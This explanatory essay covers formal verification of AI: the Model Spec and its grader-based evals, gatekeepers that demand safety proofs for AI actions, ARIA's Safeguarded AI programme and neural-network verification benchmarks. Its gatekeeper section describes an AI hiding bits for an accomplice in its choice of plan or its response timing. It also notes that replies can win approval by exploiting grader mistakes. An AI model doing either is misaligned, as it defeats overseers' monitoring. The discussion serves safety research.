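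### The Model Spec

The best-known attempt to write down how a language model should behave is OpenAI's Model Spec. The company revised it on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It is a long document in English, not a formal specification, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover.

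A prover would need a predicate Φ(c, r) that is true or false for every conversation c and possible reply r. The Model Spec doesn't define one. The most obvious reason, though not the only one, is that words like "harm" are vague.

The five values also conflict. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that a model spec is necessarily about trade-offs, and complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases. A proof would require someone to settle every trade-off in advance, including those in conversations nobody has imagined.

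Compliance also depends on facts outside the conversation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models are supposed to understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, and not just follow instructions literally. According to Mowshowitz's description of the new text, a model should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. Two users can type the same request when only one of them would endorse it on reflection.

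A proof shows that a component meets a standard fixed independently of it. The Model Spec gives no such standard where it leaves a decision to the model's judgement. OpenAI does this on purpose, because no list of instructions could anticipate every situation.

OpenAI therefore measures compliance instead of proving it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts covering 225 clauses of an earlier version of the Model Spec. In one prompt, a user asks for three haiku from a chatbot that must always answer with a single haiku. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5 Thinking, the best of the models tested, on 89%.

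The haiku rule is nearly formal, since a program can count lines and, with a pronunciation dictionary, syllables. Most clauses are less formal, but the grader is itself a program. With its random choices fixed, "the median score is at least 6" is an exact property of any conversation and reply. In principle, one could give a prover this property as Φ, although the proof would have to cover two enormous networks at once.

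This would be a substitute property, standing in for a requirement that has no formal statement. A proof would establish that GPT-5 Thinking approves every reply, but a reply can earn approval by exploiting the grader's mistakes. Guo and Wolfe don't treat the grader as the final authority. To validate their notes on compliance, they had people label sample replies, and where the grader disagreed with a label, they checked whether the note, the grader or the person was wrong.

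### Tasks with a specification but no rule

The argument's weak point is the idea that a complete specification would itself be a rule for the task. A specification only has to identify the right output, not produce it. The specification for sorting fits in one sentence: the output contains exactly the same items as the input, in increasing order. That sentence describes none of the dozens of sorting methods programmers have invented. Seshia, Desai and colleagues point out that the traditional complete specification still applies when developers train a network to sort.

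A task can be far easier to specify than to carry out. "Find the smallest factor of n greater than 1" is exact and easy to state, but finding that factor for a 600-digit number may be far beyond any computer. So even if nobody can write a practical rule for a task, somebody may still be able to write a specification for it.

The same reply does not work for pedestrians. If a specification lets a program check any proposed output quickly, the program can also do the task by trying every output until one passes. This is impractical for sorting 20 items, where there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, or for factoring a 600-digit number, where there can be around 10³⁰⁰ candidate factors. But a pedestrian detector has only two possible outputs, so any quick check of its answers could itself be used to detect pedestrians. Bollig's remark about the dog is right for the same reason.

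Chess shows that a task can have an exact specification and a short list of possible outputs and still be impractical to check. A typical position has a few dozen legal moves, and the rules determine which are best against perfect play, but in most positions no computer can work that out in a practical amount of time. Developers train networks for chess despite having this specification. The first step of the argument should therefore be that developers train networks when they have no rule that works well enough in practice, which can happen even when they have a perfect specification.

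Perception might have a slow specification too. One could call x an image of a pedestrian if some scene with a pedestrian in it would produce x:

there is a scene s such that Pedestrian(s) and g(s) = x.

This definition is no use as a detector, because it requires a search through all possible scenes. As a specification, it is exact whenever g is, and drawing a scene is easier to program than recognising one. It also counts the poster as a pedestrian, which is the cautious choice, since a real woman could have produced the same image. But it is too cautious if the scenes include people dressed as litter bins, because every picture of a litter bin then counts as a picture of a pedestrian.

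### What partial specifications add

Partial specifications also weaken the argument, because a component can lack a complete specification and still have properties worth proving. Seshia, Desai and colleagues collect many such properties. For example, if a network that approves loans would approve one applicant, it should also approve another who has a higher income and is otherwise the same. "Income" needs no interpretation because it is one of the network's inputs. Nobody has a complete definition of who should get a loan, but this requirement is exact and meaningful.

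Fairness has several formal definitions. One requires that similar applicants get similar decisions, and another requires that the chance of approval not depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. If two groups have different average incomes, a bank that lends strictly by income will usually satisfy the first and violate the second. The bank lacks agreement on which definition to use, much like Dodds's clients with their conflicting documents.

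Specifications are harder to write for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. A detector that never reports a person still satisfies properties like the one-pixel shift. Labelled photographs rule that detector out, and local robustness extends each label to nearly identical images. Together they specify the correct answer only in small regions around the labelled photographs and leave the rest of the image space unspecified.

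After these replies, the argument no longer applies to sorting, factoring or chess, or to controllers whose inputs are measured quantities, such as the distance to another aircraft. It applies only in part to loans. For pedestrians and other physical things, it holds in a weaker form than its supporters claim. People can define the object fairly well, but they lack an exact account of how it appears to a sensor and how much a detector should be able to notice. The same is true of tumours in scans, since a laboratory can often establish afterwards whether a tumour was there.

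The argument is strongest for open-ended language, where the right answer depends on what people mean, how they will use a text and which values they put first. Even there, better tools may make specification possible. Dodds notes that compilers and microkernels are easy to specify only with today's tools, which took half a century to develop. For pedestrian detection, we can at least describe the missing tool, an accurate mathematical model of how a street turns into an image. It is much less clear what tool would let us specify "care".

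## The case for proving the system's actions safe instead

A passenger cares whether a car hits anybody, and only indirectly about how its perception network labels an image. Some researchers conclude that developers should specify and prove what the whole system does, and that neither the network's weights nor its task needs formal treatment. One version applies the requirement to a complete machine, such as a car. Another puts a checker between an AI and the outside world to block every action without a proof of safety.

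### A car that keeps its distance

Seshia and colleagues propose changing the problem. Engineers should write a system-level specification, such as the minimum distance for a car, and leave the network's own task unspecified. They expect this to be easier "in many if not most cases". If the distance is 2 metres, the rule is:

for every moment t when the car is moving, and every object o, the distance from the car to o at t is at least 2 metres.

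The rule doesn't require anyone to classify mannequins or people in costume, and it is easy to prove in simple situations. Suppose the car drives at 10 metres per second towards a stationary object.

1. The brakes take half a second to respond, and in that time the car covers 5 metres.
2. The car then slows by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs another 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop.
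3. If the car starts to brake when the object is 17 metres away, it therefore stops 2 metres short.

The proof depends on speeds and brakes, which engineers can measure, and on the instruction "brake at 17 metres", which fits in a line of code. But the car doesn't know the distance. It has camera images, and a network f that estimates from each image how far away the nearest object ahead is. Let D(s) be the true distance in a scene s, and let g(s) again be the image that the scene produces. If the estimate can be up to a metre too long, the car can brake at an estimated 18 metres, and the proof still works provided that

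for every scene s, f(g(s)) ≤ D(s) + 1.

The specification is missing here too, because the condition constrains the perception network in every possible scene and contains g, which nobody can describe exactly for the real world.

The condition is still an improvement on the one for pedestrians. Engineers can measure D(s) with a tape measure, and a person dressed as a litter bin is no longer a problem, because the car has to stop for litter bins too. The car maker also learns how accurate the network has to be. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes tools that infer such conditions automatically by dividing a system into components and working out what each must deliver to the others, but inferring a condition doesn't show that the network meets it.

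"Object" is also hard to define. Raindrops, drifting leaves and plastic bags are objects, and a car that had to stay 2 metres from all of them could not drive in rain or among falling leaves. If the rule exempts harmless objects, the network has to distinguish a bag from a child, which is the kind of recognition the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. The rule also doesn't require the car to move, so a network that always reports a distance of zero satisfies the condition even though it keeps the car parked.

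Seshia and colleagues recognise that the rule depends on the car having sensors that can check it. They suggest that the car monitor the assumptions behind its proof as it drives. That works for road speed or brake pressure, but less well for a missed object, because the car would have to detect the object to notice that it had missed it.

A second sensor can help. Dalrymple and colleagues repeat a standard calculation showing that if two components fail independently, each at most once in 1,000 cases, both fail together at most once in a million. But fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, so the car maker needs evidence from the road before assuming independence.

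### Checking a proof with every action

Under the second version of the view, people check the actions an AI proposes rather than the AI itself. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can demand a safety proof even from an AI that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Seshia, Russell and Wing, generalised the idea under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their design has a specification, a verifier and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.

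A gatekeeper is a simple checker that lets an action through only if it comes with a valid proof. Suppose an AI controls the heater of a chemical tank that must stay below 50 °C.

1. People write the specification, "the temperature stays below 50 °C", and a world model, "each minute of heating adds between 1 and 3 degrees".
2. A sensor reports that the tank is at 40 °C.
3. The AI proposes to heat for three minutes and supplies a proof. The temperature can reach at most 40 + 3 × 3 = 49 °C.
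4. The gatekeeper checks every step of the proof, and checks that the proof is about this action, this model and this specification.
5. If everything is in order, the gatekeeper passes the command to the heater. It would block a request for four minutes, because the model allows 52 °C and so no valid proof exists.
6. While the heater runs, a monitor compares the readings with the model. A rise of 5 degrees in one minute would contradict the model, and a backup controller would switch the heater off.

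As with Tegmark's vericoding, this kind of proof doesn't require anyone to trust the AI or look at its weights, so opacity is no obstacle. But the result is only as good as several things the AI doesn't supply.

| Part | Who supplies it | Why anyone should rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Action and proof | The AI | The gatekeeper checks them |
| Proof checker | Programmers | It is short enough for people to inspect |
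| Specification | People, perhaps with AI help | Human judgement |
| World model | Experts or machine learning | Tests beforehand and monitoring in use |
| Sensor readings | Hardware makers | Several sensors that agree |
| Connection from gatekeeper to machine | Hardware makers | Protection against tampering |

The work in the last two rows is unfinished. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors and provable tamper detection among the problems they invite others to solve. In the tank, a sensor stuck at 40 °C would leave every proof valid but worthless.

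The proof can cover a short period instead of the whole future. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, describes this less demanding arrangement in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The system has a simple backup controller, and the gatekeeper checks only that the backup could still rescue the system after the AI's next few moves. For the car, this means checking many times a second that the brakes could still stop it in time. The proofs concern the simple controller, so the AI can be as complicated as its makers like.

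A safe action can still carry a hidden message. If 1,000 different plans would all pass the check, the AI's choice among them can convey about ten bits to an accomplice. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give the answer or refuse, which conveys one bit at most. A commenter pointed out that the time the AI takes to answer could convey more.

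### Listed DNA and harmless DNA

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design a deadly virus and then have its DNA made to order. They propose that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, criticized the proposal in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He said that proving a piece of DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

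Omohundro answered in a comment under Ammann's essay that nobody had proposed to determine automatically which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would only have to stop an AI from making anything else. If L is the list, the specification is:

for every sequence s that the machine makes, s is in L.

DNA sequences are strings of four letters, so a program can check this by comparing strings, without any biology. The alternative, "for every sequence s that the machine makes, s is harmless", needs a predicate that separates harmless sequences from harmful ones. There are 4³⁰⁰ possible sequences of just 300 letters, a 181-digit number, and whether a sequence does harm depends on what somebody puts it into, how people come into contact with the result and how their bodies react.

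Somebody still has to judge what is harmless, but the board judges one sequence at a time, can use experiments, and can leave out anything doubtful. The drawback is that nobody can make a new vaccine until the board has approved its sequence. The guarantee also covers only what the machine produces, so a user might still join two permitted fragments into a forbidden one in a laboratory.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention a different narrow requirement, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A list of banned sequences is as exact as a list of permitted ones and interferes less with research. However, it doesn't block a newly designed virus, and unless it also covers variants, it doesn't block a banned sequence with a single letter changed.

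Omohundro's reading makes the proposal practical, but the broader reading that critics object to also appears in the proponents' own papers. *Provably safe systems* describes AI that makes only biochemical designs that are "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that must reject any sequence that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health. That specification has the same problem as "misinformation", because it depends on what people do with the product.

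Ammann suggests something in between. To guarantee that a virus can't infect a human, one could pair each protein that the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus is not infectious. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and it wouldn't cover toxins, which can kill without infecting anybody. Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

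### The gap between the specification and the world

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the verified system can still fail in use if the specification doesn't match the world. Most objections to gatekeepers concern this possible mismatch. Hatfield-Dodds argued that a developer who proves an AI safe relative to a world model still has to convince people that the model matches reality, so "you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather see the effort go directly into working out what could go wrong.

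Andrew Dickson, another critic whom Ammann quotes, uses the Perseverance Mars lander as an example. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the lander would reach the ground intact, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software. Dickson concludes that proofs will only ever apply to simplified representations of the world. The guarantee covered only the software, but it was still worth having because it removed one cause of failure.

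Ammann agrees that the proofs are about models but replies that a model can be reliable without being precise. The tank's model gives a range for how much a minute of heating will add, and the proof holds as long as the true value lies within that range. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation because the model allows everything that can really happen and some things that can't.

A more cautious model lets the AI prove fewer actions safe. If the range for the heater were 0 to 4 degrees a minute, the model would be safer, but the AI could prove only two minutes of heating safe instead of three. In traffic, if the model let every parked car pull out at any moment, the AI could not prove most driving safe. Seshia and colleagues warned in 2017 that overapproximating city traffic would probably produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless in practice. Hatfield-Dodds, in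 a comment on Ammann's essay, called it "risible" to claim that sound and useful overapproximations are feasible.

Ammann's example of a successful model is the simulation used to train Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, and the developers approximated it with three imaginary springs. This was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that the springs have no certified limit on their error. The robot shows that a rough model can be useful, but a sound model is harder to achieve.

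Some of the disagreement is about how much the proposal promises. Dickson took its supporters to be claiming failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe objected that the specification can include probabilities, for example by requiring that the chance of harm stay below a stated limit. Dalrymple and colleagues show how uncertainty about the model weakens the result. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. ε has to be estimated by observing the world, so the guarantee can't be stronger than the evidence for the model.

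Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed". However, the guarantee is conditional, and a monitor can detect when the condition fails. It has to do so early enough for the backup to act. For example, 17 metres from a wall is too late to discover that the brakes are weaker than the model assumed.

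Omohundro replies that a complex system with no proof of safety is probably unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit the flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that fits them. A safety property without a proof must therefore fail in some situation that the axioms allow. This reasoning is correct, but the axioms here are the world model, and a proof doesn't cover what the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs didn't prevent this because they didn't cover the hardware.

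A better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where others can criticise them. This is a reason to prefer gatekeepers to a vague assurance that testing went well. It doesn't help where nobody can write the assumptions down, as in conversation. Dalrymple and colleagues say that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed model of the world in which people follow the advice. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would, like the formula for honesty, require access to what the chatbot knows.

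Ammann accepts the limit and doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. Power grids, supply chains and industrial research are better candidates, since people understand them well enough to model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to show that gatekeepers are feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to show that they matter. Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the proposal was less than a year old and funded projects were still under way.

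### What became of Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was supposed to provide the demonstration through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA used "gatekeeper" in a broader sense, for an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It planned to try the idea on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

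In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped its planned second round of physical applications, which were meant to show a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service. The plan rested on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. By mid-2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* described that hypothesis as falsified.

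Ammann, who has since taken over as director, also gives a political reason. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that international agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time. None of these reasons is a technical failure, but the change of plan means the programme has not supplied the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for. Some of the groundwork continued, including a project on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

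The money now goes to tools for formal modelling and proof, and to computer security. ARIA is offering £20 million to between three and six teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The current version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* requires applicants to state which attacks and assumptions their proofs cover. A separate team will try to break each system. Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

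This has a precedent in an earlier American military programme, where attackers failed to defeat formally verified components on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. A firewall's behaviour is also much easier to verify than behaviour on a street. Its inputs are data packets in formats that people defined, so it needs no perception component, and engineers can write down which packets it should let through.

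The programme is due to end in late 2027, and hopes to extend its work to power grids and other physical systems later. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the search for proofs, people will mainly need to be able to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore also paying for tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.

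## Whether weight matrices resist proof when a specification exists

The opacity claim is easiest to test on networks that already have an exact specification. If opaque weights are the obstacle, proofs about these networks should also fail.

### Collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. To give its advice, researchers trained 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles for its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

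Every input is a measured quantity, so a specification can refer to it directly. In 2017 Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks to test their verifier, Reluplex, and researchers still use them. The first covers a distant, slow intruder:

for every x, if the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, and the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, then the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.

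Low scores are favourable, so the property keeps the network from rating "clear of conflict" very badly when the other aircraft is slow and more than ten miles away. The specification is partial, because a network that gave every piece of advice a score of 0 would satisfy it. None of the ten properties guarantees that the two aircraft will miss each other.

The first proofs took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that verifiers have improved greatly since then. The organisers of this annual contest run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. They check the first four ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. The six-hour limit for the whole set leaves 116 seconds for each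 instance.

Three of the 13 tools settled all 186 instances, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took less than three seconds on most of them. Researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write another of the three, Vibecheck, over two months.

A verifier succeeds when it finds a counterexample, even though the counterexample shows that the network violates the property. A newer benchmark tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input grows. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of the benchmark's properties.

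About half of the 186 original instances can be settled without splitting into cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation, settled 92 of them this way. For the rest, it helps that the networks have only five inputs. A verifier can cut the input region into smaller boxes, on which bound propagation is more accurate, instead of splitting on the 300 ReLUs. Halving the range of each input gives 32 boxes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so doing the same would give 2^3,072 boxes, a number with more than 900 digits.

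The organisers don't check the proofs. They count "proved" as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. For ACAS Xu, tools from three teams reached the same totals without a penalty, so an error is unlikely. But verifiers do make mistakes. On one set of 60 instances in the competition, some with counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, α,β-CROWN received one penalty and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, received eight. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

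### Specifications from physics and data

Grid operators solve an optimisation problem called AC optimal power flow to decide how much each generator should produce. Researchers have trained networks to predict the solution, and physics and the equipment's ratings supply much of the specification. One of the competition's benchmarks uses four kinds of constraint:

- The net power at each node equals the sum of the flows in the lines that meet there.
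- The flow in each line stays within the line's limits.
- Each generator's output stays within its limits.
- Each voltage stays within its limits.

The verifier has to prove that the prediction never breaks a constraint by more than a set tolerance, for any electricity demand close to a given pattern. The constraints involve sines and cosines, which the competition's older specification language could not express. The benchmark therefore calculates the violations inside the network itself, in extra layers after the prediction. Of the 69 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 62, found counterexamples for six, and left one unresolved.

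These trained networks have up to 680,000 parameters (weights and constants) and up to 402 inputs. Still, each proof covers only demand near one pattern for which the designers already knew a workable solution. The variations in demand also don't exactly match what physics allows. A prediction can satisfy all four constraints and still waste money, because none of them requires the cheapest solution.

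For a database index, the specification comes from the data. A program uses an index to find where in a sorted table to look for an entry, and a learned index uses a network to predict that position. Because the table is known, the correct positions are known too. Each property requires the network to map every search key in a given range to a position within a specified range.

The same benchmark includes networks that estimate how many records a database query will match and networks that choose the quality of a video stream. Some of their properties require that a larger input produce a larger output. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the benchmark, and Vibecheck proved 184.

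The original learned index is a tree of small networks, where the first picks which one makes the final prediction. This resembles the modular designs that Russell and colleagues recommended to make verification easier. But the benchmark's designers had to replace the tree with one larger network, because choosing between networks requires a "switch" operation that verifiers handle awkwardly or don't support. In this case, the more modular design was harder to verify because of that operation, not because of opacity.

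Verifiers can also prove properties of a network's behaviour over time. In one benchmark, a network steers a simplified drone. Engineers assign every state of the drone a number V, which works like energy. If V falls at each step, the drone settles at its target. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck resolved all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while no other tool resolved more than nine. Another small network, trained to imitate the equations of flight, simulates the drone's motion, so these proofs are only about a model of the drone, a limitation that critics of gatekeepers point out.

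The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. The networks take 400 to 800 sensor values as input, but many of the properties allow only 2 to 16 of them to vary at a time. Seven tools settled all 62 instances.

### Rounding

Even with an exact specification, rounding can make a proof wrong about the deployed network. Float32 stores 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but the next whole number it can represent is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again, and the order of operations matters:

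(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Both lines add the same three numbers, and only the second gives the exact answer.

Rounding also makes verification competitions hard to judge. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by no more than a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. But a property that holds exactly may fail once its conditions are relaxed, so one tool could prove the property while another refuted it, and the organisers could in principle have to accept both answers.

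Since 2026 the organisers have run every proposed counterexample through one fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. The input must meet the specification's conditions exactly. If the output does too, the counterexample is valid and overrules any tool that reported a proof. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool that proposed it still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. It makes borderline cases reproducible, but the reference program also rounds, so a different computer might still give a different result.

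Murray searched for false certificates and found none for ordinarily trained classifiers at practical distances. Murray also built a certifier that stays sound when the network runs in float32.

It extends a simple check for exact arithmetic. Let m be the margin by which the winning class beats another class at input x, and let L be a limit on how fast that margin can change as the input moves. If m is greater than L × ε, no input within distance ε of x can reverse the order of the two classes.

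A float32 network has no such limit L, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical. Murray keeps the L of the exact network and adds two allowances. E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε. With m now measured on the float32 network, the condition becomes:

m > L × ε + E₁ + E₂

The certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and it takes a few milliseconds per input. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but the certifier itself is Python code that has not been proved correct.

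A stricter condition certifies fewer inputs. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the share of test images certified fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. For one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. The drop is larger for CIFAR-10 because the photographs have large input values compared with the distance ε, which makes the rounding allowances large compared with L × ε. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since a classifier of handwritten characters with the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network lost only 1.16 percentage points.

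Most of the lost certificates were probably true, but the method couldn't confirm them. Also running the network once in a 64-bit format to measure its actual rounding error brought the CIFAR-10 figure back up to 32.95%. The method certifies nothing in a 16-bit format.

### Weights written from rules

The specifications so far have been mostly partial, and the weights have come from training. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with complete specifications and no training. Claude, Anthropic's language model, was given a rule in plain language and an empty network of fixed shape. Without using any examples, it wrote a short Python program that sets every weight.

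The team certified 12 of 15 such networks as exact in float32 on every input in a stated domain. One of the 12, which works out the day of the week, had to be corrected first because it had a constant of 4 where it needed 5, so every answer was one day off. A thirteenth computes US income tax for 2024, and the team proved that its result is within $1.90 of the correct amount on incomes up to $2 million. The other two decode noisy signals and detect motion, and these tasks have no exact answer to certify.

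| Rule | Weights | Inputs covered | How the proof covers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum for card numbers | 31,298 | All 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits | Reduction to 145 cases |
| Whether a Sudoku grid is valid | 177,878 | All 9⁸¹ filled grids | Comparison of the weights with a pattern, plus a counting argument |
| Routing of internet addresses | 1,320 | All 2³² addresses | A run of all 2²⁰ patterns of the bits that matter |
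| Day of the week | 19,207 | All dates from 1600 to 2399 | A run of every date |
| Whether a chess king is in check | 194,618 | Boards with one white king and the kings apart | A logic solver, once for each square |
| Shortest paths | 177 | Networks of roads of any size, up to a distance of 4,096 | Induction |

The card checksum, known as the Luhn algorithm, shows how a proof can cover so many inputs.

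1. The algorithm doubles every second digit, adds together the two digits of any result above 9, and sums everything. The card number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10.
2. Each of the 16 digits contributes between 0 and 9, so the total lies between 0 and 144.
3. In the network Claude wrote, the hidden units depend on the digits only through this total.
4. The 10¹⁶ possible strings therefore lead to only 145 different cases, and a program can check them all in about a tenth of a second.

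The shortest-path network needs a different argument because the road map can be any size. Each place on the map stores a number c, which is 4,096 minus the shortest distance found so far. In each round, the network compares c with m, the largest value obtained by subtracting the length of the connecting road from a neighbour's number. It keeps the larger of the two by computing ReLU(c) + ReLU(m − c). The team checked this formula on all of the roughly 17 million pairs of whole numbers that can occur, and a proof by induction extends the result to every map.

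Running a float32 network on every possible input normally proves results for only one order of additions. Theorem 1 in *Spec2Weights* removes this restriction for some networks. Its simplest form applies when all inputs, weights and constants are whole numbers. If the absolute values of the terms a unit adds, including the constant, never sum to more than 2²⁴, float32 computes that unit without rounding, whatever the order.

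The proof is short. The unit's partial sums are whole numbers, and none can be larger in absolute value than the sum of the terms' absolute values. Float32 represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly, so it never rounds. ReLU doesn't round either, so the next layer also receives whole numbers and the same argument applies there. The full theorem allows fractions such as 3/8, whose denominators are powers of two, by counting in units of the smallest fraction.

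For a unit that computes 3a − 2b + 5c + 1, with a, b and c between 0 and 10, the absolute values of the terms sum to at most 30 + 20 + 50 + 1 = 101, far below the limit of 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. The terms 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ from the earlier example have absolute values that sum to 2²⁵ + 1, which is over the limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The largest sum is 44,405 in the checksum network and 1,297,920 in the day-of-the-week network, both below the limit.

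Weights such as 0.01 have no exact binary form, so the theorem can't cover them. For a network that reads Roman numerals, Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead bounded the total error at 0.0088, well below the 0.5 needed to change the answer.

The certificates hold only for the arithmetic they assume. Some graphics chips save time by switching to 16-bit formats, and one of these formats can represent only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. The shortest-path network has to store 4,096 − 5 = 4,091 as soon as it crosses a road of length 5. That number is odd, so the network is wrong from the first step.

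Proofs also found errors that testing missed. The shortest-path network had passed every test on maps of up to 200 places, but the certificate showed that it would fail at distances above 4,096. For a chain of roads, each of length 5, the certificate predicted the first error at the 820th place, and it appeared there. The team also altered single weights in four of the networks. The exact checks caught all 567 alterations that broke a network, but tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of them.

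In a second experiment, fresh sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote networks for 30 newly invented rules. The team certified 25 of the networks as exact at the first attempt. The other five computed taxes and were within $0.11 at every whole dollar of income up to $2 million. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, met the same standards on 23 of the 30 rules, and on 25 when it could think for longer and run its code.

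These results show that a large matrix of float32 numbers is not necessarily hard to prove things about. But Claude wrote these weights as small whole numbers in a simple structure, which training normally doesn't produce. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained networks of the same shapes on examples, the Sudoku networks got every test grid right, but the checksum networks did no better than guessing after about ten million examples. The checksum is hard to learn partly because, as the team proves, when the digits are random, any 15 of the 16 reveal nothing about whether the number is valid. The team certified only the networks Claude wrote, so there is no proof that the trained Sudoku networks are correct.

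A written network also has limited practical value. Bhattacharjee and colleagues remark that for a rule that stands alone, the program itself is simpler than the network. They see a use for written networks in hardware that runs only networks, or in models that mix exact and learned parts. All of the certified networks do tasks that have an exact specification.

### What is still hard

A trained network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the competition's benchmarks, where most time limits were a few minutes or less.

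| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Database index and related tasks | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
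| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
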